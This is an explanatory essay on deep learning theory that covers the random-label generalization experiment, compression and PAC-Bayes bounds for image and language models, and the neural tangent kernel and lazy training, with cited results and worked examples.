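# What a scientific theory of deep learning should deliver

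## What is missing when every weight is known

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs without writing out their rules. A programmer sets up a flexible formula, called a neural network, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers in it until its outputs fit a collection of examples. These numbers are called weights or parameters, and a network can have a dozen of them or many billions. Image classifiers, speech recognisers and language models are all made this way. Researchers who work on the theory of deep learning try to explain why the procedure works and predict what it will produce, but they disagree about what a finished theory would contain.

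That disagreement seems odd at first, because nothing in the system is hidden. An engineer can print every weight at every step of training and the rule that updates it. Anyone with the starting weights, the data, the order of the examples and the rule can repeat the training and get the same network. Repeating the training therefore predicts any network perfectly, but nobody considers it a theory.

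### A network that judges mangoes

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of judging whether a mango is good from two numbers, its colour (0 for dark green, 1 for dark brown) and its softness (0 for rock hard, 1 for mushy). Suppose a buyer has tasted twenty mangoes and sets up a network with three neurons in its middle layer. Each neuron multiplies the colour by one weight and the softness by another, adds a third number, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A final neuron takes a weighted sum of the three outputs and adds a constant, and a positive total means "good". The network has thirteen adjustable numbers, nine in the middle layer and four in the final neuron.

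Training starts from random values. A loss function then scores the network on the tasted mangoes. The simplest loss is the share of wrong answers, though in practice people use a smooth stand-in, because a count of mistakes usually does not move when a weight changes by a hair. Gradient descent works out how steeply the loss rises or falls with each weight (the gradient) and shifts every weight a little way downhill, over and over:

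θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ is the list of thirteen numbers, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The learning rate and the number of neurons in the middle layer are hyperparameters, settings that someone picks before training begins. People mostly train large networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from a few examples at a time.

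Suppose the finished network misjudges one of the twenty tasted mangoes and three of the next twenty from the same stall. Its training loss is 5 percent and its test loss is 15 percent, so its generalization gap, the difference between them, is 10 points. The buyer cares only about the test loss, but gradient descent works only on the training loss. Many boundaries may separate the good tasted mangoes from the bad ones without a mistake. One is a gentle curve, another is a jagged line that loops around each bad fruit, and they classify the next mango differently. A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to return one such solution rather than another that fits equally well.

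### Why a rerun is not a theory

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out that the full calculation of activations, losses and gradients is in a trivial sense a perfect explanation of anything a network does, but they object that it has no use beyond the case at hand. Rerunning the mango network reproduces the 15 percent, but if we changed the learning rate or added a fourth neuron, we would have to run it again to get the new figure.

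In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) made an earlier version of this complaint about trained networks. They observed that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that people who read the code do understand it. After training, the network has millions of weights, all open to inspection, but neither they nor anyone they knew felt able to say how it tells a cat from a dog. They think understanding requires a compact description. Tic-tac-toe, for example, allows 255,168 different games, but three rules are enough to never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) sets about the weakest possible standard, a description more compressed than a list of all the weights and activity values.

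According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to derive it from laws and particular circumstances, and so to show that it was to be expected. For example, Newton's laws and a few facts about Mars and the sun yield the future position of Mars. A rerun of training has much the same form, with the update rule as the law and the data and starting weights as the circumstances. If that derivation still seems to explain nothing, the likely reason is its size, since its circumstances include the entire dataset, while the facts about Mars fit on one line. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity, and compares a theory of everything in a network to a map as large as the world.

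### The random-label experiment

The rerun does not explain why a network that fits its training examples also does well on new ones, a question theorists concentrated on for decades. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested the usual answers with a simple experiment. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Then they replaced every training label with a class drawn at random. A frog might now be labeled "truck", and there was no longer any relationship between images and labels to learn. They trained the same networks again on these labels, with the same optimizer and hyperparameters.

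They did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. These are the accuracies for three of the networks, in percent, with all the usual safeguards against overfitting switched off:

| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100.0 | 85.75 |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100.0 | 9.78 |
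| Plain three-layer network, CIFAR-10 | true | 100.0 | 52.39 |
| Plain three-layer network, CIFAR-10 | random | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53 | 59.80 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20 | 0.11 |

With random labels, test accuracy is necessarily no better than guessing. The training accuracy is surprising, because gradient descent still fitted the meaningless labels and needed only a small multiple of the usual training time. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random noise, the networks fitted those too. When they randomised only some of the labels, training accuracy stayed perfect, while test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels, towards the 90 percent expected from guessing.

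The explanation most theorists then favoured shows what this rules out. Classical statistical learning theory measures the capacity of a class of models, which is roughly how flexibly it can fit any labels. If the capacity is low relative to the number of examples, the generalization gap is probably small, whatever the source of the data. Networks with over a million weights have high capacity on paper, but perhaps SGD only ever reaches a small, simple subset of the settings those weights allow, so their "effective" capacity is low.

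Sterkenburg and colleagues explain how the experiment shows that the reachable subset is not simple. If it were, the gap between training and test error would be small on random labels as well. Test error on random labels is bound to be about 90 percent, so training error would also have to be near 90 percent, but it was zero. Yet the same network generalizes well on true labels. Since the two runs differ only in their labels, no account that cites only the architecture, its size and the training procedure can explain why only one of them generalizes.

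One standard measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, comes very close to being the experiment written as a formula:

R = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

The σᵢ are coin flips of +1 or −1, one for each of the n examples, and h ranges over all the models in the class. R is how well the best model matches the coin flips on average. A class that can fit random labels perfectly has an R of about 1, the maximum, so the resulting limit on test error is useless. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d features each. For twenty mangoes with two features each, 42 weights are enough.

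The safeguards against overfitting did not account for the difference either. The small Inception network scored 85.75 percent on the CIFAR-10 test images without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images), and 89.05 percent with both, so most of its performance did not depend on them. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where turning off all the safeguards lowered accuracy by about 18 points.

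Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, disputes the paper's title, arguing that generalization never needed rethinking because much simpler models behave in the same way. A polynomial of order 150, with a penalty that grows with the order of each term, fits a straight line to straight data but can still fit pure noise. Such a model can represent almost anything but is biased toward simple solutions, and Wilson holds that older theories that account for this bias do separate true labels from random ones. The objection is fair, but it does not overturn the negative finding, since Wilson agrees that the capacity of the whole class does not explain the result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, draws the same conclusion and considers other explanations, such as norms, compression, the geometry of the data and the bias of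 the algorithm.

### From what is possible to what happens

In 2016, "deep learning theory" mostly meant one project, which the retrospective LessWrong essay *The paper that killed deep learning theory* describes as extending statistical learning theory to networks trained with SGD, in the hope of deriving limits on error that would fit practice. The essay admits that its title exaggerates, but the experiment did expose a mismatch. A theorem that holds for every possible source of data cannot rely on the special structure of real data, such as photographs of frogs, and that structure evidently accounted for much of the networks' success.

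Simon and colleagues describe what followed as a move from a mathematical study of what is possible to a scientific effort to explain systems that people had already built. Failed theorems were part of the reason, but so was the discovery that trained networks have structured internal representations and show regularities across tasks and sizes that no one had derived. Researchers doing this new work prefer accurate predictions of the typical case to proofs about the worst one. Because a proof is no longer the obvious end product, they no longer agree on what counts as success, and they now use four standards.

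### Four things to ask of a theory

A guarantee is a proved upper limit on how often the network will be wrong about new fruit from this stall, and it holds with a stated probability. Wilson cites a guarantee that a CIFAR-10 network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6 percent, with a probability of at least 95 percent. A guarantee fails if it is vacuous, meaning too weak to exclude anything, or if its assumptions do not hold, as when next month's mangoes come from a different orchard.

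An advance prediction is a quantitative statement about the outcome of a particular training run. Someone makes it before the run, and it fails if the number is wrong. To be useful, it must also take much less compute than the run, since otherwise one could just do the run. Deriving a result that was already known when the theory was built is retrodiction, which counts for less because the builder could shape the theory to fit the result. Jeffares and van der Schaar illustrated this with a parody. They rounded the weights of several networks and counted the prime numbers among them. The count tracked test performance through two well-known oddities of training, but nobody would rely on it to predict how the next network will perform.

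Someone who asks for a mechanism wants to know which parts and steps the trained network uses to compute its answer. In the mango network, one neuron might become active only for fruit that is too soft and another only for fruit that is too green, and the last neuron might reject a mango if either is active. Such an account fails if deleting the "too soft" neuron does not make the network accept mushy fruit, or if the account is no shorter than the list of weights. Simon and colleagues consider this line of research still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement.

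An effective theory describes a network through a few aggregate quantities instead of its individual weights, and includes the limits within which it works. This approach follows thermodynamics, which engineers used to improve steam engines without tracking individual molecules. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, argue that the microscopic laws of a network are already known, because people programmed them, and that the task is to find the regularities that emerge in networks with very many neurons. An effective theory fails if the details it omits change the outcome within the range where it is supposed to hold.

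Lillicrap and Kording doubt the physics analogy, at least for brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, while each brain cell may be unique and carry a long memory. The weights of a trained network look more like brain cells than atoms. But their argument concerns compact models that could do the task themselves, such as recognising objects. It may not apply to a theory that forecasts only the test loss, since such a theory does not have to recognise anything.

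### Predicting, guaranteeing and explaining

A theory can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. The rerun, for example, predicts the 9.78 percent exactly but explains nothing about it.

It is also possible to guarantee a network's performance without understanding why it performs well. The small Inception network got 14.25 percent of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images wrong. If no one used those images to choose the network, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true error below about 15.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. The proof would be the same for a decision tree or any other classifier, so it cannot explain why this network does well.

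It is also possible to have an explanation without the other two. Zhang and colleagues looked at linear models with more weights than examples, where infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. SGD that starts from zero changes the weights only by adding multiples of the training examples, and the only perfect fit it can reach this way is the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. This explains which solution training reaches. But on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a preprocessing step cut the test error of such a model from 1.2 to 0.6 percent while the norm rose from about 220 to 390. Using the smaller norm to predict which version would do better on new digits would have given the wrong answer.

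## Generalization bounds, from small networks to language models

Capacity measures failed the random-label experiment because they describe a whole class of networks, most of which training never produces. A compression bound gives a guarantee about the trained network itself, based on how well it fits the training examples and how small a computer file could describe it.

### What each bit costs

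Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, write the bound in this form:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ]

Here h is the trained network, R̂(h) is its training loss on n examples, and R(h) is its expected test loss. The loss can vary over a range of width Δ, which is 1 for an error rate. L is the length in bits of a code that describes the network, and δ is the probability that an unlucky draw of training data makes the guarantee fail. The second term on the right is therefore an upper limit on the generalization gap. The guarantee requires that the examples are independent draws from one source and that the coding scheme is fixed before anyone looks at them.

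For Δ = 1, the proof starts with a single network chosen in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). But training uses the data to choose the network, so the guarantee has to hold for every network that training could have produced. We therefore divide the total failure probability δ among them, assigning δ·2^(−L) to a network with an L-bit code. These shares add up to at most δ, provided that no code is the beginning of another. Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to a network's share and solving for ε gives the square root, which grows with L because longer codes have smaller shares.

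Wilson uses an equivalent version that replaces 2^(−L) with a prior probability P(h). The bound holds even if the prior is wrong or training does not use it, though a badly chosen prior makes the bound loose.

With 60,000 training examples, as in MNIST, and δ = 0.05, a code of 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) adds about 0.215 to the error bound. Storing a million weights at 32 bits each adds about 13.6, which makes the bound vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1. In general, the bound is vacuous unless the code is shorter than about 2.9 bits per training example.

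Running a network that has memorized random labels on its training images recovers those labels, so the network's code must be about as long as a list of them. Each random choice among ten classes takes 3.3 bits to record, which is already over that threshold. A network trained on true labels may have a much shorter code, because the labels follow from the images by some rule. The bound, unlike Rademacher complexity, can therefore distinguish the two training runs.

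### From handwritten digits to web text

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy found this pattern in 2017. Wilson reports that their bounds were non-vacuous for networks trained on MNIST and vacuous when the labels were noisy. They used PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"), which cover a random choice of weights from a distribution Q instead of one exact setting. The KL divergence between Q and a prior distribution P then replaces the code length. It measures how far apart the two distributions are, and is roughly the number of bits needed to describe a random draw from Q to someone who knows only P. A broad Q needs few bits because nobody has to specify which draw it was. The drawback is that the guarantee applies to a network with randomly perturbed weights.

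Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained the 16.6 percent limit for CIFAR-10 in 2022, with a bound that also applies to networks with fixed weights. Language models then raised two new problems. First, their usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct next token (a word or part of a word), has no upper limit, so Δ would be infinite. Theorists capped the loss by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into every prediction. Second, tokens in the same document are not independent examples, so theorists proved a version of the bound for sequences. According to Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Lotfi's group obtained bounds for GPT-2 and LLaMA2 in 2024 by combining quantization (storing each weight with fewer bits), fine-tuning and compression.

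In 2025 Marc Finzi and colleagues extended the bounds to models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed computing budget. Qiu and colleagues give their limit on the gap as:

gap ≤ C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C

V is the number of different tokens, Σ reflects how much the loss varies, and C is essentially the code length divided by the number of training tokens. The units are nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. Finzi's group stored each weight in 4 bits, which makes C about 0.14 nats at 20 training tokens per weight. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the upper bound on the gap is then at least 2 nats per token. This is loose but not vacuous, since blind guessing gives a loss of 10.8 nats per token. C stays at 0.14 for a model of any size, because weights and tokens grow together. For the bound to tighten substantially with scale, the code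 length must grow more slowly than the number of weights.

### Requential coding

Such a code should exist, because if someone trains a network with billions of weights on a handful of examples, everything needed to rerun the training fits in a small file.

In prequential coding, an older technique, the sender transmits the training data and the receiver repeats the training. At each step the sender compresses the next batch using the model as trained so far, so the total code length equals the area under the training loss curve. Most of those bits record which particular sentences were in the data, so the code would keep growing even if the model had nothing left to learn. When Qiu and colleagues applied the method to models with 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens, the code was longer than the file of uncompressed weights.

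Requential coding does not transmit the real data at all. It involves two networks, a teacher that trains on real data and a student, which is the network that the code describes. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on the student's starting weights, its update rule and a seed for a random number generator. Every training step then goes as follows:

1. The shared seed defines a numbered list of candidate batches, sampled from the student's own current predictions.
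2. The sender, who has both networks, picks a candidate by a rule that makes the chosen batch a fair sample from the teacher.
3. The sender transmits only the number of that candidate.
4. The receiver regenerates the batch from its number, and both sides train the student on it, so their two copies remain identical.

Suppose the texts that the teacher can produce make up one eighth of what the student produces, and are otherwise equally likely under both. The sender will need to look at about eight candidates, and a number of that size takes about 3 bits, however long the texts are. If the two networks agree completely, the first candidate will do. In general the average cost of a step, in bits, is at most

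KL(Q‖P) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Q‖P)) + 5.21

where Q is the teacher's distribution over batches and P is the student's. The code length is the sum over all steps. Neither the number of weights nor the unpredictability of the data appears in it, only the disagreement between the two networks. With batches of half a million tokens, the second and third terms are negligible.

To send these messages, the sender would have to search through roughly 2^KL candidates at each step, which is infeasible for large batches. Qiu and colleagues instead draw each batch directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. The bound still holds because it only requires that the code exist. They also estimate that for a model with 100 million weights, the actual code length would almost certainly be within 1 percent of the computed one.

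The guarantees improve with scale. Qiu and colleagues trained models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, split into single characters. When they held the data fixed at 2 billion characters and increased the model from 1.7 million to 247 million weights, the guaranteed loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character. Blind guessing would give a loss of 4.56. When they increased the data along with the model, at 20 characters per weight, the guaranteed gap fell to 0.26 nats at the largest size. Larger models also needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, even as the number of weights grew about a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that part of this comes from computing power, since decoding a larger model means running a larger model.

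On their other two datasets, the code length per weight falls as a power law in model size when they leave out the smallest models and fit the five largest on each. If that trend continued indefinitely, the guaranteed gap would shrink to zero, but this is an extrapolation and not part of the guarantee.

The bound also gets worse as a model memorizes its training data. When a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the penalty rose faster than the training loss fell, and the guarantee was best after about one pass. A code using 4 bits per weight would have had the same length throughout training.

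### Guarantees for fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning makes short codes much easier to find. If the base model existed before anyone drew the new training examples, the encoder and decoder can both treat it as given, so the code only has to describe the change to its weights.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did this for a kind of training in which a model writes answers and a program checks them, for example by running tests on its code. The model's answers are random, which the usual bound does not allow for. Zhu and colleagues generate the random numbers separately from the model, so the answer is a fixed function of the question, the random numbers and the weights. The penalty then has one part for unseen questions and a smaller part for the model's randomness. Sampling more answers shrinks the smaller part.

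They trained a teacher in the ordinary way, used it to train a student whose update had very few adjustable numbers, then rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. With a base model of 4 billion weights, the students kept 84 to 97 percent of their teachers' performance in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percent of the students' measured accuracy and exceeded the base model's accuracy in all four domains.

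Lamb, Torr and Rudner studied models that decide whether another model's answer is safe (*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, 2026). In their most extreme setting, they adjusted a judge with 8 billion weights using one number per layer. The numbers for its 32 layers took 2 bits each and a shared scale took 16, for a total of 80 bits, not counting small items such as the random seed. Trained on 792 examples, this judge had a test error of 14.3 percent and a guaranteed maximum error of 38.2 percent. A different judge, trained by the same method on 300,567 examples from another dataset, had a test error of 16.2 percent and a guaranteed maximum of 16.9 percent.

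These figures require the base model to be independent of the examples used for the guarantee, as Lamb and colleagues state, but this is hard to check. Zhu and colleagues include public question sets such as MMLU and ARC in their general-knowledge data. If the base model's developers had already trained on those questions, the condition would fail and the guarantee for that domain would not follow.

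### Which network the guarantee covers

Most of these guarantees apply to a compressed substitute, such as a quantized network or a student network, not to the original network. Than and Phan object that a guarantee for the substitute need not carry over to the original. They propose a bound for unmodified networks and report, for example, a guaranteed error of at most 0.3 for an image classifier whose measured error is 0.2.

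But their computable bound fails the random-label test. Its penalty depends on how the training images are spread over regions of the input space, and the network affects it only through the range of the loss. In their example, the penalty is at most 0.3. Zhang and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on random labels and reached a training error of 4.8 percent. With that penalty, the bound would guarantee this network a test error below 35 percent, but its actual test error was 99.9 percent. The theorem's stated conditions, independent examples and a bounded loss, do not rule out this case, so the theorem cannot be right as it stands.

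Unmodified networks are difficult for a deeper reason. Many bounds rely on uniform convergence. This means that, on a typical training set, the gap is small in either direction for every network in some set at once. In *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan (2021) shows that any bound of this kind is vacuous in some settings with more parameters than examples. The argument dates from a 2019 paper with Zico Kolter, and a linear classifier is enough to illustrate it.

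Suppose each input has one informative coordinate, which is 0.07 for one class and −0.07 for the other, and 10,000 coordinates of random noise whose squares add up to about 1. A linear classifier's weights are the sum of 100 training inputs, each multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. On a new example, the informative coordinate contributes about 0.5 to the score of the correct class, and the noise typically shifts the score by only 0.1, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

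Suppose we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example. The reversed dataset is exactly as likely as the original. But the classifier's weights contain a copy of each example's original noise, which now contributes −1, so the score falls to about −0.5 and the classifier gets all 100 reversed examples wrong. Its true error is still nearly zero, so the gap between its true error and its error on the reversed dataset is almost 1. A uniform-convergence bound has to hold for this classifier on this dataset too, so it cannot be much below 1, even if it covers only classifiers that training would produce.

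The compression bound has the same limitation because its proof works equally well in both directions, so it must be vacuous for this classifier under any code. The bound does work for a simplified classifier that uses only the informative coordinate, which takes about 15 bits to identify. Compressing a network can therefore remove the traces of particular training examples that make the original hard to certify.

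No coding scheme removes the difficulty in general. A scheme fixed in advance can give short codes to only a small share of all possible networks. If the true labels follow a rule outside that share, and the learning method suits the rule, the network will generalize well but the bound will still be vacuous. Michael Gastpar and colleagues have proved impossibility results of this kind for measures meant to be tight in every setting. A tight bound must therefore assume something about the data or the learning method.

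### Why not just use a held-out test?

Anyone who only wants a guarantee can get one by testing on held-out examples, as with the small Inception network. With 10,000 held-out examples, the true error is at most 0.012 above the measured one, with 95 percent confidence. For a compression bound on 60,000 training examples to be that tight, the network would have to be compressed to about 21 bits, less than three characters of text. A language model that goes through its data only once can be tested without setting any examples aside, because it can be scored on each batch before training on it.

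Holding out data has a drawback when examples are scarce. Lamb and colleagues varied the share of data they set aside and found that the compression bound was tighter than the held-out bound when the share was small. The held-out bound became tighter once they set aside about 10 percent of their two smallest datasets, which had 792 and 1,344 examples, while 1 percent was enough on a dataset of 28,984.

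They also defend their bounds by arguing that a held-out test cannot show how generalization depends on simplicity, because it gives the same guarantee to two models with the same measured error, even if one has a code a thousand times longer. This is true, but the dependence in their own guarantees comes partly from the formula, which contains the code length. On the largest dataset, the judge with the better guarantee had the higher test error. Standard fine-tuning produced a judge with a test error of 14.1 percent and a vacuous guarantee, while the compact method gave the same base model the 16.2 percent error and 16.9 percent guarantee described above.

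Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio explain in *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) why this is no contradiction. A short code is sufficient for a small gap under an upper bound of this kind, but not necessary, so a network with a long code can still generalize well. The standard fine-tuned judge must generalize for some reason that this code does not capture. It may have a much shorter description that nobody has found.

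Wilson nevertheless thinks compressibility is the explanation, because networks are biased toward simple solutions and a simple solution that fits the data will provably generalize. The case is fairly strong. Code length separates true labels from random ones, as any explanation must, while a held-out test can only record that difference after the fact. Compressibility also makes sense of why very large networks succeed, since requential coding shows that they can have shorter descriptions than small ones. But the gaps that the bounds guarantee are still much wider than the measured ones, so compressibility accounts for only part of how well these networks perform.

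The bound also doesn't explain why training finds compressible solutions, because it holds for any method of choosing a network. Wilson suggests that simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights than complex ones do, and that adding weights increases the simple solutions' share. In support, Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit the training data. They found that these networks generalized about as well as ones trained with SGD. That would make the optimizer less important than many theorists assume. Wilson still calls the stronger bias toward simplicity in larger models an open question.

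A short code also does not ensure that a network will perform well on data from a different source. Zhu and colleagues prove a guarantee for that case, but it requires labelled examples from the new source that were not used in training. The formula then no longer includes the code length, so the guarantee amounts to a test on held-out data.

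## The neural tangent kernel and the limit that replaced it

Compression bounds don't explain how gradient descent arrives at a particular network. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) derived the whole course of training, from the random starting weights to the final predictions, for the special case of networks with infinitely wide hidden layers. Physicists make a similar idealization when they derive the gas laws for an infinite number of particles, and those laws still describe real gases well. But the infinite-width idealization removed something that real networks rely on, and theorists later found a different infinite-width limit that keeps it.

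### Deriving the kernel

Write f(x; θ) for a network's output on an input x when its weights are θ. Close to the starting weights θ₀, a straight-line approximation is accurate:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how steeply the output on x rises with each weight. The linearized network is linear in its weights but not in its inputs, so its boundary between good and bad mangoes can still be curved.

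Suppose the loss is half the sum of squared errors on the training examples, where example i has input xᵢ and label yᵢ. A step of gradient descent then shifts the weights by −η Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀). Substituting this into the approximation gives the change in the output on any input x:

Δf(x) = −η Σ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

K is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It measures how much a correction on one input changes the output on another. If the network gives a soft brown mango too low a score, the step raises the score of that mango, and it shifts the score of every other mango in proportion to K. The individual weights no longer appear in the equation. As long as K stays the same, the equation is linear and we can solve it without running the training. If the starting output is zero, training ends at

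f(x) = Σ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where the numbers cᵢ are the ones that make f fit every training label. This is kernel regression, a method that statisticians understand well.

All of this depends on K staying fixed. But K is computed from slopes, and in a real network those slopes change as the weights change.

### Why the weights barely move

Consider a network with one hidden layer of m neurons and a single number x as its input:

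f(x) = (1/√m) Σ vⱼ φ(uⱼx)

The activation function is φ, and the weights uⱼ and vⱼ start at random values of about 1 in size. The m terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is about √m in size, and the factor 1/√m brings the starting output to about 1 in size.

Because of the same factor, the output's slope with respect to any single weight is only about 1/√m. A gradient step is proportional to the slope, so each weight also moves by about 1/√m. But all the movements push the output in the same direction, so their combined effect is m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1. With 10,000 neurons each weight moves by about 0.01, and with a million neurons by about 0.001, yet the output changes by the same amount.

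K is an average over the neurons in this network. With very many neurons, K is the same for practically every random initialization, and it changes little during training because no neuron changes much.

Jacot and colleagues proved this for fully connected networks of any depth with a smooth activation function. As the hidden layers widen, the kernel converges to a fixed formula that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights, and it stays constant throughout any fixed period of training. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, note that this proof takes the layer widths to infinity one after another. They proved a version for layers of equal and finite width, trained for any length of time, in which the network's prediction on a new input is within a chosen tolerance of the kernel's.

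The theorems explain why gradient descent can reach zero training loss. The loss has many saddle points as a function of the weights, and training might stall at them, but the squared loss is convex as a function of the network's outputs. With a fixed kernel, gradient descent therefore drives the loss to zero, provided that the kernel is positive definite. Jacot and colleagues proved that this condition holds for inputs on a sphere and most activation functions. They also showed that the error along each of the kernel's principal components shrinks as e^(−λt), where t is the training time and λ is the component's eigenvalue. The network therefore learns the components with large eigenvalues first, which is a reason to stop training early if those with small eigenvalues are mostly noise.

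*What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2021) cites a standard bound on the generalization gap of kernel methods, which applies to the neural tangent kernel. The bound is small when the labels lie mostly along the kernel's largest principal components. Random labels are spread over all the components, including the small ones, so the bound distinguishes them from true labels, which any explanation of the random-label experiment must do.

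### How wide is wide enough?

These results are rigorous, but they require enormous widths. A theorem by Arora and colleagues gives a width sufficient for the kernel to be close to its limit before training starts. This width grows with the sixth power of the depth and the inverse fourth power of the tolerance. For ten hidden layers and an error of 0.1, in a kernel whose values reach 11, it is more than 100 trillion neurons per layer, up to a constant factor. The necessary width may be far smaller, so only experiments, not the theorem, can settle whether real networks behave differently from the limit.

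A difference is also to be expected, because training at infinite width does not change any hidden neuron's activation on a given mango. Jacot and colleagues remark that the lower layers still learn collectively, because many tiny changes add up in the output. But no neuron comes to respond to softness unless it already did at the start. This limit therefore has no feature learning, which is the change in these internal representations in response to the data.

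### Testing the kernel against real networks

Nobody can train an infinitely wide network, but one can compute its kernel and solve the regression. Arora and colleagues found an exact and efficient way to do this for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. They compared the kernels with ordinary networks of 1,024 channels per layer on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation or other aids. These are the test accuracies, in percent, for an architecture that averages its features over the whole image before classifying it:

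| Layers | Network | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.81 | 70.47 |
| 4 | 80.93 | 75.93 |
| 6 | 83.75 | 76.73 |
| 11 | 82.92 | 77.43 |
| 21 | 83.30 | 77.08 |

The best kernel reached 77.43 percent accuracy, about 10 points above any earlier method with a fixed kernel, and the matching network scored 5.5 points higher. The kernel corresponds exactly to an infinitely wide network, so the gap implies that finite width has benefits. Although the kernel accounts for most of the accuracy, Arora and colleagues concluded that theories of the infinite-width limit probably cannot fully explain why networks succeed.

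*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that the fixed kernel results from the scale of the model's output rather than from width itself. The paper calls training "lazy" when the model behaves like its linearization throughout, and the opposite, in which features change, is now called "rich" training. Any smooth model whose output starts at zero becomes lazy when that output is multiplied by a large enough number. The multiplied output can reach the labels after a tiny movement of the weights, and the slopes barely change over such a short distance.

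They also derived a test that needs only the untrained model:

κ = (distance from the starting outputs to the labels) × (curvature) / (slope)²

Here the slope is the size of the first derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, and the curvature is the size of the second derivatives. Training is lazy if κ is much smaller than 1. Multiplying the output by 100 makes both the slope and the curvature 100 times larger, so κ falls by a factor of 100.

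To test how lazy training affects accuracy, Chizat and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the output multiplied by ten million. A wide version of VGG-11, a convolutional network, scored 61.7 percent on the test images, against 89.7 percent with normal training. A wide ResNet scored 56.7 percent, against 91.0. These gaps are much larger than the one Arora and colleagues found, partly because the lazy networks had not fitted even their training data. Their training accuracies were 61.0 and 55.0 percent, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a badly conditioned linear problem, in which some components are so small that training hardly makes progress on them. The comparison therefore doesn't separate slow optimization from poor generalization.

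In a smaller, cleaner experiment, Chizat and colleagues generated labels with a "teacher" network of three neurons and trained a "student" of 50 neurons on 1,000 examples with 100 inputs each. With small starting weights, the student generalized well, and in a two-dimensional version its neurons turned towards the teacher's three directions. With large starting weights, the neurons stayed where they were. The student still fitted the training data, but its test loss was much worse.

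### Comparing rates instead of scores

A gap of five points can look large or small depending on the dataset, and the better method at one size may be the worse one at another. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore compared how fast the test error falls as the training set grows. The error roughly follows a power law in the number of examples (a scaling law), and the exponent sets the rate. On a task of telling dogs from horses in synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, they measured these exponents:

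| Model | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.307 | about 10 times as much |
| Its kernel at infinite width | 0.213 | about 26 times as much |
| Its kernel at actual width | 0.185 | about 42 times as much |

The network's advantage or disadvantage at one dataset size is therefore a poor guide to its performance at larger sizes, because the gap between the curves widens with more data. The network kept its higher exponent when Vyas and colleagues varied the width from 16 to 1,024, changed the learning rate by moderate factors, and changed the optimizer. They do not claim that this holds for every dataset.

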